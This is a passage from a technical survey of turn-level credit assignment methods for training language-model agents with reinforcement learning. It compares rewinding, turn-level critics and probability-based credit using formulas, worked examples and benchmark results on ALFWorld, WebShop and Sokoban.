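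One study took failed rollouts of an untrained 3-billion-parameter vision-language model in five simulated environments, restored the state just before the pivot step, where the mistake occurred, and sampled one new continuation. The new continuation earned a higher return than the old one in 3.3% of cases in Sokoban, the lowest rate, and in up to 56.6% in the other environments. The rate was 17.7% in PrimitiveSkill, a robot-arm task. Restoring the state one turn later, after the mistake, lowered the rate to 0.9% in Sokoban and 8.3% in PrimitiveSkill. Adding written advice to the prompt changed the results only slightly.

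A higher return does not necessarily mean that the agent finished the task. The task should be impossible to finish after the pivot step, so the 8.3% on PrimitiveSkill presumably reflects better partial scores, and some of the 17.7% may as well. The Sokoban result also shows that restoring states can be of limited use when the agent is weak. Even if every improvement in Sokoban were a solved puzzle, four continuations would all fail 87% of the time and leave the trainer no success to compare with the failures.

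Zhou and colleagues consider rewinding too resource-intensive for training and impossible in many real environments. Experience with RAIL suggests that the overhead is manageable when the trainer branches rarely and a simulator can restore its state. Zhou and colleagues' own training method, also called PIVOT, never rewinds. The model learns to locate the pivot step from a collage of screenshots and a log of actions. A copy of the model given this diagnosis then re-scores the tokens of the failed rollout, and training combines those scores with GRPO. PIVOT generates no second continuation, so it does not create a shared state. However, labeling the first examples requires a simulator that can check whether a task is still solvable.

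They report an average accuracy of 0.90 over the five environments, 8% higher than supervised training followed by GRPO. This result supports using the diagnosis as a training signal, but it does not show whether training with actual rewinding would have done better.

### Where rewinding fails

On a live website, the trainer can restore its own browser but not the website's servers. Prices change, items sell out, and a login may expire between two continuations. Repeating the recorded clicks may lead to a different page or place the same order twice. A recorded copy of the site avoids these problems, but only for pages saved in advance.

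A simulated user whose memory consists of text can be restored exactly, but a real user remembers the first conversation and would answer the same question differently the second time.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email, making a payment or breaking an object with a robot arm. The trainer could save the state just before such an action, but each continuation that takes the action would still have a real effect. To avoid this, the trainer would have to simulate the action, and the accuracy of the comparison would then depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

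Continuations from a perfect snapshot can still differ by chance. A tool may fail after the restored turn in one continuation and work in another, so part of the difference in outcome between two actions is still luck unless the trainer replays the same random schedules for both. If the snapshot includes the environment's random-number generator, every continuation can instead get the same outage.

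## How does a turn-level critic assign credit?

A critic can estimate the value of a situation that occurs only once, so the trainer needs neither a matching state from another rollout nor a way to rewind the environment. The critic predicts the return from the agent's history, and after each batch the trainer adjusts the critic's weights to bring its predictions closer to the actual returns. All predictions come from the same weights, so training on one rollout also changes the predictions for similar histories.

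Suppose a shopping agent has found the right shoes on a results page and has eight turns left. No other rollout contains the same text, but in some the agent found the right lamp or coat with about as many turns left, and most of those rollouts succeeded. A trained critic will probably give the new history a high value too. It can also distinguish the two visits to the ALFWorld countertop that state matching treated as the same state, as long as its input still includes the turns where the agent picked up and heated the egg.

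The drawback is that histories with similar text can have different expected outcomes. Zhang therefore treats a critic's output as a prediction standing in for credit until someone compares it with actual continuations or interventions.

### From tokens to turns

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, give a simple turn-level version. The state $s_n$ is the whole history up to the latest observation, and the action $a_n$ is the model's entire response to it. GAE then runs over turns:

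$$\delta_n=r_n+\gamma V(s_{n+1})-V(s_n),\qquad \hat A_n=\delta_n+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{n+1}.$$

The critic is a pretrained language model with a new output layer, the value head. The trainer takes the critic's prediction at the last token of each observation as $V(s_n)$. Training minimizes the squared difference between $V(s_n)$ and the discounted return from turn $n$ onward. Every token of the response in turn $n$ receives the same advantage $\hat A_n$. After the last turn, the next value and the next advantage are zero.

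For example, a three-turn rollout succeeds and earns a final reward of 1, with no discount. The critic predicts success rates of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 before the first, second and third turns, respectively.

| Turn | Value before the turn | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.9$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.30 | +0.53 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.20 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
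| 3 | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The second turn made things worse, so it gets negative credit at $\lambda=0$. At higher values of $\lambda$, its credit includes some of the later success, so it is positive but still the lowest of the three turns.

Standard PPO software for language models applies the same formulas to tokens, skipping those that the environment wrote. This makes the decay factor $\gamma\lambda$ hard to use. With a decay of 0.95 per turn, a reward keeps $0.95^{10}=0.60$ of its weight after ten turns. If the same decay applies per token and those turns contain 5,000 tokens, the reward keeps only $0.95^{5000}$, or about $10^{-111}$. Keeping 0.60 would require a decay of about 0.9999 per token. Even then, a turn with 2,000 tokens of reasoning would shrink the credit of everything before it by 18%, while a 20-token command would shrink it by 0.2%.

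Li and colleagues conclude that token-level PPO must keep both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1. But at $\lambda=1$ the critic only supplies a baseline for each situation and can't separate the effect of a good action from bad luck or a mistake later in the rollout. If the unit is a turn, the trainer can lower $\lambda$ slightly and partly separate these effects. In their WebShop tests, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$ worked best.

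They also argue that a token-level critic is harder to train because the state usually grows by one token but sometimes by a whole tool output, and that the critic therefore learns an average over the two kinds of transition. It is unclear why the critic would average them, since it can distinguish them from the text, and at $\lambda=1$ its training target is the observed return, which does not depend on how the text is divided.

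### ArCHer and DigiRL

Turn-level critics for language models are older than GiGPO and the other group methods for agents. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, published one in February 2024. They put a critic that judges whole responses above a policy that learns token by token. Their critic has two parts, which they train by minimizing

$$\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\bar V(s')\big)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\big(V(s)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2.$$

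The bars mark copies of the networks that are updated more slowly, which keeps the targets stable. In the second expression, the current policy generates a new response $a$ to a stored history. The policy then learns by REINFORCE, with $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ as the reward at the end of each response. This step requires no interaction with the environment, and the critic can keep learning from old rollouts.

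Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on several tasks, including Twenty Questions, where the agent has to identify one of 157 words and loses a point for every turn that does not end the game. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average of −17 points, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Part of this hundredfold difference comes from ArCHer reusing old rollouts, which PPO discards. There is some evidence that the turn-level critic also matters, because they could not get DQN, a token-level method that reuses old data, to achieve anything on these tasks.

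Their upper bound on the error of the estimated advantages is larger for a token-level critic than for a turn-level critic by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the maximum length of a response. This factor is 7.6 for 64 tokens and $\gamma=0.95$. But a larger upper bound does not mean that the error itself is larger, which weakens their theoretical argument. Most of their experiments used GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, though a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned a simpler version of Twenty Questions much faster than GPT-2 did.

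DigiRL (June 2024) uses critics to cope with an unpredictable environment. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter vision-language model to operate Android phones, where advertisements pop up, search results change order and pages sometimes fail to load. One value function predicts success from the instruction and the last two screenshots. For a turn $h$ before the last turn $H$, the advantage is

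$$\hat A_h=\lambda^{H-h}r+\big(1-\lambda^{H-h}r\big)\big(V(s_{h+1})-V(s_h)\big),$$

where $r$ is 1 if the rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed. In a successful rollout, actions near the end get most of their credit from the outcome. In a failed rollout, only the change in predicted value counts. The trainer keeps the actions whose advantage exceeds one divided by the number of turns allowed, and teaches the model to imitate them. With a limit of ten turns, an action that raised the predicted success rate from 0.3 to 0.5 would pass this test even if the rollout failed later.

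A second value function predicts success from the instruction alone. It serves the same purpose as the running success rate that Xu and Ding store for each task, but it can also estimate success on instructions the agent has never tried. The trainer uses its predictions to favor successes on difficult tasks.

DigiRL succeeded on 71.9% of general test tasks and 67.2% of web-shopping tasks, compared with 61.5% and 57.8% for imitating successful rollouts without value functions. Each figure averages two runs on 96 instructions. In an ablation on the shopping tasks, the turn-level advantage and the loss function each accounted for about 12% of performance. The loss function treats success as a yes-or-no classification, whereas most critics minimize a squared error.

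### A critic with access to the answer

An agent often has to act without information that the trainer has. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives such information to the critic. In one task, the agent writes a Python function from a vague description and can question a simulated user for up to ten rounds. The user is a language model with access to a reference solution, and ten hidden unit tests determine the reward. During training, the critic also receives the reference solution, which the agent never sees.

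Access to the reference code makes it easier for the critic to estimate a question's value before its benefits appear. Suppose the agent asks whether the function should ignore capitalization. If the reference code converts everything to lower case, the critic can immediately identify the question as useful. A critic that sees only the conversation would first have to learn which questions tend to help with which kinds of function.

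The hidden information does not make the baseline invalid. The reference solution, $c$, is fixed before the rollout begins and the agent's choices cannot change it, so the argument that Mao and colleagues made for future random inputs applies here as well. If the advantages are exact, they also average to the right value:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[Q(s,a,c)-V(s,c)\mid s\big]=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

An agent that happens to guess a hidden requirement gets credit for the guess on that task, but it loses credit for the same guess on tasks with a different requirement.

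SWEET-RL has no value head. The critic is a language model, and its score for a turn is the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens of the agent's response. Training uses pairs of rollouts for the same task, one better ($\tau^+$) and one worse ($\tau^-$), and a Bradley–Terry objective, which raises

$$\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A(s_t^+,a_t^+,c)-\beta\sum_t A(s_t^-,a_t^-,c)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The total score of the better rollout thus rises relative to the worse one, and the critic has to work out which turns made the difference. The policy then learns from the turn scores.

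Zhou and colleagues chose this design because a value head generalized poorly in their experiments. They attribute this to its training objective, which is very different from the next-token prediction the model was built for. With Llama-3.1-8B, SWEET-RL raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods. They trained on a fixed set of past conversations (15,000 for the programming task), so value heads may generalize better when the agent keeps producing new rollouts. SWEET-RL requires a reference solution for every training task, which an open-ended search or shopping task may not have.

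### Turn-PPO and the GRPO crashes

In December 2025, Li and colleagues compared GRPO, token-level PPO and Turn-PPO on WebShop and a text version of Sokoban. They used Qwen2.5 models and a small Qwen3 model, which can either write a long chain of reasoning before acting ("think") or answer directly. The table gives average rewards.

| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
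| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no thinking | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

GRPO crashed in three of the five settings, while both forms of PPO finished in all of them. Turn-PPO clearly outperformed token-level PPO in Sokoban, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop. The results have no error estimates, so the WebShop gains could be due to chance. A critic also didn't make long reasoning useful on WebShop, where Turn-PPO reached 0.55 with thinking turned on and 0.80 without it.

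Li and colleagues tried to repair GRPO in the setting where it crashed most often, WebShop with thinking.

- They removed the division by the standard deviation, in case it caused large swings in the advantages. The run still crashed.
- They removed the KL penalty, which might have been too strict for a model that writes so much. This changed very little.
- They used more tasks per batch and fewer rollouts of each. This only delayed the crash.

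They blame the crashes on noisy estimates and on giving every turn the same advantage, which together would make the model overtrain on easy turns. None of their experiments tests this explanation directly. The fixes they tried failed, which rules out some simple causes for one model on one task but does not show that GRPO must fail on agents.

Besides changing the advantage, Turn-PPO computes PPO's probability ratio for the entire response, as the product of all the token ratios. If every token in a 300-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, each token's ratio is only 1.001, but the product is 1.35, which exceeds the upper clipping limit of 1.2. Turn-PPO clipped far more often than token-level PPO, and Li and colleagues believe that this made training more stable. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of clipping from that of turn-level credit.

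The critic's learning rate had to be five to ten times the policy's, and Li and colleagues chose $10^{-5}$ for the critic and $10^{-6}$ for the policy. Even small changes could stop learning or make it diverge. PPO worked best with a single rollout per task, which allowed more tasks in each batch and kept the critic from overfitting to a few of them, but GRPO benefited from more rollouts per task as long as it remained stable. The study covers only these two simulated tasks and leaves real websites and physical environments to future work.

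*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the VETTA method, later ran the same methods on a visual version of Sokoban and on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. In Sokoban, the sparse reward consists of a reward for solving the puzzle and a small penalty for invalid commands. The dense reward adds a reward for moving a box onto its target and a penalty for each step.

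| Method | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Token-level PPO | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

This result agrees with the earlier Sokoban result and suggests that turn-level credit has a larger advantage. Both studies found little benefit on WebShop, and in the newer study token-level PPO did slightly better there than Turn-PPO. In Sokoban, one push can make the puzzle impossible, so the value can change sharply within a single turn. A wrong click in WebShop usually wastes only a turn or two, so there is less for a critic to detect.

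Chen and colleagues also point out that the PPO baseline in the GiGPO paper gave every response the final reward and ran GAE separately within each one. That baseline never compared the values of successive turns, so its weak ALFWorld result is little evidence for or against turn-level critics.

### Combining turn and token credit

Turn-PPO gives the same advantage to every token in a response, although only some of them may have mattered. VETTA, published in October 2026, adds a correction for each token. A shared critic has two value heads, one that predicts the value before each response and another that predicts it before each token. The trainer runs GAE separately over turns and tokens, and combines the results for token $j$ of response $k$:

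$$\hat A_{k,j}=A^{\text{turn}}_k+\alpha\Big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}-\frac1{L_k}\sum_{i=1}^{L_k}A^{\text{tok}}_{k,i}\Big),$$

where $L_k$ is the number of tokens in the response. The term in parentheses averages zero over the response, so the turn advantage alone sets its average credit. VETTA uses a decay for turns ($\gamma=\lambda=0.95$) and none for tokens.

Without decay, all tokens in a response share the same later return, and the subtraction removes it. The correction for token $j$ is $\alpha$ times the amount by which the response's average predicted value exceeds the value predicted just before that token. Suppose the critic's predictions before the four tokens of a response are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.5, so with $\alpha=1$ the corrections are +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The second token raised the prediction from 0.4 to 0.6, but the first token, which left it unchanged,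 gets the same credit.

The correction can still help on average, because the mean includes predictions made after later tokens, and these depend on the token being evaluated. If the critic were exact and all responses had the same length, the correction would strengthen each token's ordinary gradient in proportion to how much of the response comes after it. The first token would get nearly $1+\alpha$ times its usual weight, and the last token would keep its usual weight. With a real critic, errors in the predicted values also enter the update.

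Chen and colleagues tested the parts on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\alpha=3$.

| Credit given to the policy | What the critic learns | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Token advantage | both values | 67.4% |
| Turn advantage | both values | 59.8% |
| Sum of the two, not centered | both values | 55.0% |
| Turn advantage plus centered correction | both values | 72.8% |
| Token advantage | token values only | 44.8% |
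| Turn advantage | turn values only | 68.0% |

Centering raised success from 55.0% to 72.8%. VETTA's advantage over plain turn-level credit is less certain. A critic trained only on turn values reached 68.0%, and its average partial-credit score was slightly higher than VETTA's (84.5 against 83.6). With 500 test tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and each result comes from one trained model.

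The result also depends heavily on $\alpha$, which Chen and colleagues set separately for each benchmark.

| $\alpha$ | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9% | 59.7% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| 3 | 79.8% | 73.8% |

With $\alpha=1$, the best setting for ALFWorld, VETTA's success on WebShop would be well below that of the turn-only critic. Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld's replies show clearly whether a turn made progress, while WebShop benefits more from distinguishing the words in a search. If so, $\alpha$ would need to be tuned for each new task.

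A shared critic with two value heads did better than two separate critics or one head that predicted both values. It reached 93.6% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, compared with 89.3% and 58.4% for the separate critics, and 91.4% and 65.0% for the single head.

VETTA's critic copies only the first two of the policy model's 28 layers. Compared with a critic that copies all 28, it cut the time spent on the critic in each training step from 152.0 to 19.7 seconds on ALFWorld and from 92.2 to 7.9 seconds on WebShop, and it led to higher success on both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues do not establish why success was higher. Perhaps a small critic overfits less when it learns from only 128 rollouts per update.

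With the 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop, each about one point above the next-best critic. At 1.5 billion parameters, it leads GiGPO figures from 2025 by about 6 points on both benchmarks. Against the newer GiGPO results from Ren and colleagues, it leads by only 2.6 points on ALFWorld and trails by 2.0 on WebShop. VETTA's error bars come from testing one trained model three times.

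### Clipping whole actions

In *CAPO*, which first appeared in April 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues compute GAE over turns much as Turn-PPO does. They then look for a probability ratio for the policy update that treats short and long responses alike.

Let $z_i$ be the change in the log-probability of token $i$ since sampling. If these changes are independent, the spread of their sum grows with $\sqrt L$ for a response of $L$ tokens, so Turn-PPO's product ratio clips long responses more often. Averaging the $z_i$ has the opposite effect, because the spread then shrinks with $\sqrt L$ and long responses are rarely clipped. CAPO divides by $\sqrt L$:

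$$w=\exp\Big(\hat\mu+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(z_i-\hat\mu)\Big).$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average change over all tokens in the batch. Subtracting it keeps a general drift from pushing long responses further than short ones. In real training runs, the variance of the sum grew as $L^{0.90}$, close to the $L^1$ that independence implies.

The following comparison uses turn-level advantages throughout and changes only the ratio. The model is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

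| Ratio | ALFWorld success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratio for each token | 84.3% | 73.8 |
| Product over the response | 74.3% | 68.7 |
| Average of the log changes | 89.3% | 75.1 |
| Division by $\sqrt L$, not centered | 90.7% | 76.2 |
| CAPO's ratio | 92.9% | 78.1 |

The product ratio, which Turn-PPO uses, did worst. This casts some doubt on the idea that clipping whole responses explains Turn-PPO's success. But the best clipping limit depends on the scale of the ratio, and CAPO's limit is only 0.001. If all five versions used that limit, the product ratio would have been at a disadvantage.

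Ordinary PPO reached 76.4% on ALFWorld and a score of 70.2 on WebShop. Turn-level credit alone therefore added about 8 points on ALFWorld, and the new ratio added about 9 more. The same two changes added 3.6 and 4.3 points, respectively, on WebShop. So at least half of CAPO's gain over PPO comes from how it scales and clips updates, which a group-based method could also adopt.

The ratio's division by $\sqrt L$ also scales the gradient before clipping, so each token in a 400-token response counts half as much as one in a 100-token response. Like GRPO's division by rollout length, this changes the objective to favor short good responses and long bad ones.

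Wang and colleagues also varied the discount on WebShop, with $\lambda=1$, to compare turns and tokens as the unit of GAE.

| $\gamma$ | Score, GAE over tokens | Score, GAE over turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| 0.99 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| 0.95 | 63.0 | 73.5 |

Without a discount, turn-level and token-level training differ by only 1.1 points. Most of the turn-level version's advantage appears at a discount of 0.99, where it improves and the token-level version gets worse. Rollouts averaged about five turns and 250 tokens, so at 0.99 the final reward keeps about 95% of its weight at the first turn but only 8% at the first token. Token-level training did not collapse even at 0.95, where the final reward keeps only about three millionths of its weight at the first token. WebShop rollouts are short, and these experiments also gave intermediate rewards for correctly formatted tool calls.

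Wang and colleagues set $\lambda=1$, so the bootstrapped differences in value cancel and the critic only supplies a baseline for each state. They say, however, that the critic distinguishes actions through these differences.

CAPO did best on every benchmark in the paper, including searching for academic papers and answering questions with Wikipedia. Averaged over three seeds, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 58.2% of WebShop tasks with CAPO, 50.0% with GiGPO and 44.2% with GRPO. On ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, CAPO reached 86.6% and GiGPO 79.1%.

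### How critics fail

A new value head starts untrained. If it predicts 0 everywhere, then with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$ the last turn of a successful ten-turn rollout gets an advantage of 1 and the first turn gets 0.35, whatever the agent did in them. Every turn of a failed rollout gets 0. Random predictions are worse because they also rank actions arbitrarily. Zhou and colleagues found that ArCHer improved more slowly at first than an older method with a fixed policy, and attributed this to the time its critic took to become accurate.

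Bootstrapping can turn a wrong prediction into a wrong update. Suppose one action leads to a state with a true value of 0.2 that the critic rates at 0.7, and another leads to a state that it correctly rates at 0.6. At $\lambda=0$, the first action appears better by 0.1, although it is worse by 0.4. With $\lambda=0.9$ and no discount, an error in the next state's value has a tenth of the weight it has at $\lambda=0$. If later predictions are accurate, the first action then correctly appears worse, by 0.35.

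These errors do not always average out, because the policy learns to choose whatever the critic overrates. To limit this, ArCHer trains two copies of its critic and uses the lower prediction. The problem is worst when the agent cannot try the overrated action and discover the mistake. When Zhou and colleagues trained ArCHer on a fixed set of old Twenty Questions games with the same policy update as before, its average score fell to −20, the lowest possible score. With an update that kept the policy close to the recorded actions, the average was −14.1.

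The critic's input can also omit relevant history. DigiRL's critic receives only the last two screenshots, so it cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in what the agent did earlier. It then predicts an average of their values, and bootstrapping from that average causes the same kind of error as the false match at the ALFWorld countertop. Giving the critic the full history avoids this error, but the longer input takes more compute to process.

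Training can become unstable even with the usual settings. In the CAPO experiments on ALFWorld, the loss of the token-level PPO critic swung widely and the agent's reward stayed below 0.6, while the reward with CAPO approached 0.9. VETTA's $\alpha$, CAPO's clipping limit and Turn-PPO's learning rate, which works only within a narrow range, also need tuning. Loosening CAPO's clipping limit from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered its ALFWorld success rate from 92.9% to 83.6%.

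A full-size critic also requires a lot of memory and computing time. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes per trainable weight, so a 7-billion-parameter critic takes up about 112 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of each computation. In CAPO's WebShop runs, updating the critic took 101 of the 190 seconds in each iteration, more than updating the policy and collecting the rollouts combined. VETTA's two-layer critic took up only about 4% of each training step, so much of this overhead may be avoidable, although Chen and colleagues measured it only with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

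## Can a language model's own probabilities supply turn-level credit?

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including an action the agent has taken or an answer it has not yet given. Three recent methods turn these probabilities into credit for individual turns, without needing matching states or a critic trained on returns. iStar compares the probabilities that two models give to the same action. TRACE tracks how the probability of the correct answer changes as the agent gathers information. AgentOPSD compares one model's probabilities with and without a written hint.

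All three methods keep the group advantage and adjust it turn by turn. The adjustment depends on the action being evaluated, so errors in it bias the expected gradient.

### iStar: a reward model trained on pairs of rollouts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, designed iStar for tasks where states rarely recur, such as open-ended conversation. They train a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside the policy. With $s_t$ as the history, its score for a turn is

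$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad\beta=0.05,$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the rollouts. The score is positive when the reward model gives the response a higher probability than the policy did.

The reward model learns from pairs of rollouts of the same task, one better ($\tau^+$) and one worse ($\tau^-$), by raising

$$\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t(\tau^+)-\sum_t r_t(\tau^-)\Big).$$

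SWEET-RL trains its critic with a similar objective, but iStar needs no reference solution and keeps learning from fresh rollouts. The objective depends only on each rollout's total score, so a single pair of rollouts cannot show which turn mattered. The reward model has to learn which turns matter from the kinds of response that appear in many successful rollouts or many failed ones.

The trainer standardizes the scores over all turns in the group to get $A^S$ and adds this to the rollout-level advantage $A^E$ with equal weight. In the earlier group of eight, a turn in a failed rollout that scores one standard deviation above average gets $-0.775+1=+0.225$, so iStar can reward a good turn in a failed rollout. The method also provides a signal when every rollout in the group fails.

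The table gives success rates. Each 7-billion-parameter result is the average of the best validation scores from three seeds, and each 1.5-billion-parameter result comes from one seed.

| Method | WebShop, 7B | Visual Sokoban, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1% ± 1.7 | 85.6% ± 2.8 | not reported |
| RLOO | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 | 71.9% |
| GiGPO | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 | 72.7% |
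| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 | 80.5% |

The lead over GiGPO is clear in Sokoban, but on WebShop with the larger model it is smaller than the variation between seeds. The Sokoban result is hard to interpret because the policy receives images of the board, while the reward model starts from a text-only Qwen2.5 model. Its scores presumably reflect only the agent's written reasoning and moves.

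Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on SOTOPIA, where two language models play out a social situation and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well the agent reached its goal. With Llama-3.1-8B on the hard scenarios, iStar raised GRPO's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

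In single-seed ablations on WebShop, RLOO alone reached 76.6% success and full iStar 89.1%. Adding the turn scores to the final reward before computing one advantage gave 81.3%, and scoring tokens instead of turns gave 82.0%. Success was also sensitive to the weight on $A^S$, falling to 79.7% at a weight of 0.5 and to 78.1% at 2. All these rates are multiples of 1/128, so each was probably measured on 128 test episodes, with a standard error of about 3 points.

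By default, iStar's reward model is as large as the policy and also needs training, so iStar saves no memory compared with PPO and a full-size critic. Liu and colleagues report that iStar adds little computation relative to collecting rollouts, and that it generally does better than the baselines with the same GPU hours.

### TRACE: how likely is the correct answer now?

Mosaic, described earlier, credits a session for raising the log-probability of the correct answer. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to each tool call of a search agent. According to *A$^2$TGPO* (2026), an earlier method, IGPO, used the current policy's probability of the answer. TRACE instead uses a frozen copy of the starting model, so a given transcript's score stays the same throughout training.

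Let $S_k$ be the transcript after $k$ tool calls and $\bar\ell_k$ the average log-probability per token that the frozen model gives to the correct answer at that point. TRACE defines a gap, a value and a credit:

$$d_k=\epsilon-\bar\ell_k,\qquad V_k=\log(d_0/d_k),\qquad \delta_k=V_{k+1}-V_k,$$

with $\epsilon=0.1$ in training. A call that halves the gap earns $\log 2=0.69$, whatever the size of the gap.

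Suppose an agent makes three calls, which gives four states.

| State | $\bar\ell_k$ | Gap $d_k$ | Value | Credit for the call that led here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_0$: question only | −3.9 | 4.0 | 0 | |
| $S_1$: a search returns a useful summary | −1.9 | 2.0 | 0.69 | +0.69 |
| $S_2$: the agent repeats the search | −1.9 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| $S_3$: the agent opens the page with the answer | −0.4 | 0.5 | 2.08 | +1.39 |

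The credits add up to the difference between the last value and the first, because the intermediate gaps cancel:

$$\log\frac{4}{2}+\log\frac{2}{2}+\log\frac{2}{0.5}=\log\frac{4}{0.5}=2.08.$$

The repeated search receives no credit. The agent also can't gain credit by opening a misleading page and then recovering, because the loss and the later gain cancel.

However, training does not use these one-step credits directly. A search may return only a link, with the answer appearing once the agent opens it, so TRACE gives each call a weighted average of the next three changes:

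$$c_k=\frac{\sum_{u=k}^{h}0.8^{\,u-k}\,\delta_u}{\sum_{u=k}^{h}0.8^{\,u-k}},\qquad h=\min(k+2,\,T-1),$$

where $T$ is the number of calls. In the example, the three credits become +0.65, +0.62 and +1.39, so the repeated search earns almost as much as the useful one. The total is 2.65, compared with 2.39 if the agent had skipped the repeat. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the exact cancellation holds only for the one-step credits.

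Calls whose three-step window reaches the end of the rollout also receive part of the outcome advantage. The trainer multiplies the resulting turn credit by 0.2 and adds it to GRPO's advantage. If the example rollout succeeds in a group with three successes out of eight, the calls get +1.68, +1.74 and +1.98, so the useless repeat now ranks above the first search. If the rollout fails, they get −0.80, −0.85 and −0.75, so training still discourages the useful search. A useful early call in a longer failed rollout gets a somewhat higher advantage, because the extra outcome term applies only near the end.

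Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions that require at least two documents, with eight rollouts per question and up to 60 tool calls per rollout. The larger model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. The average covers BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, and three benchmarks that use the open web.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | Average, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average, 30B |
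|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.2% | 13.4% | 8.4% | 16.7% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 29.5% | 36.4% | 32.5% |
| GiGPO | 27.7% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 29.7% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 34.0% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

GRPO accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained models, and TRACE adds another 5 to 6 points. GiGPO did worse than GRPO on every benchmark. This fits the concern that anchor states help little in open-ended search, although the paper does not report how often states recurred. These comparisons appear to be based on single training runs.

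In ablations with the 4-billion-parameter model, the log-ratio gave 35.5% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, and the plain change in $\bar\ell$ gave 32.4%. Removing the averaged credit lowered accuracy to 30.0%, the same as GRPO. A window that was too long lowered it to 28.9%, and too much weight on the turn credit lowered it to 31.1%. A frozen model taken from step 200 of training did about as well as the starting model (36.1% versus 35.6%).

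TRACE doesn't train an additional model, but its frozen model must score the answer after every tool call. Tao and colleagues compute these scores in one batched pass on a separate server and don't report timings.

### AgentOPSD: a running belief about success

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. In self-distillation, both are the same model, but the teacher's prompt contains additional information. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, give the teacher a "skill", a short text about useful subgoals and actions that keyword matching retrieves from a library. The evidence from turn $k$ is the log of how much more likely the skill $c^+$ makes the student's action:

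$$e_k=\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid c^+,s_k)-\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k).$$

AgentOPSD adds this evidence to a belief that the rollout will succeed. The belief starts at the group's success rate $\bar R$, and older evidence slowly fades:

$$E_k=0.95\,E_{k-1}+e_k,\qquad B_k=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\bar R}{1-\bar R}+E_k\Big),\qquad \Delta B_k=B_k-B_{k-1}.$$

Using log-odds gives the same evidence less weight once the outcome seems settled. The trainer standardizes the changes $\Delta B_k$ within each rollout, reverses their sign if the rollout's advantage is negative, and uses the result to scale the advantage. The table shows three turns from a group in which three of eight rollouts succeeded.

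| Turn | Evidence $e_k$ | Belief afterwards | Change | Advantage if the rollout succeeds | Advantage if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.62 | +0.24 | +1.41 | −0.70 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.81 | +0.19 | +1.35 | −0.74 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.79 | −0.02 | +1.16 | −0.85 |

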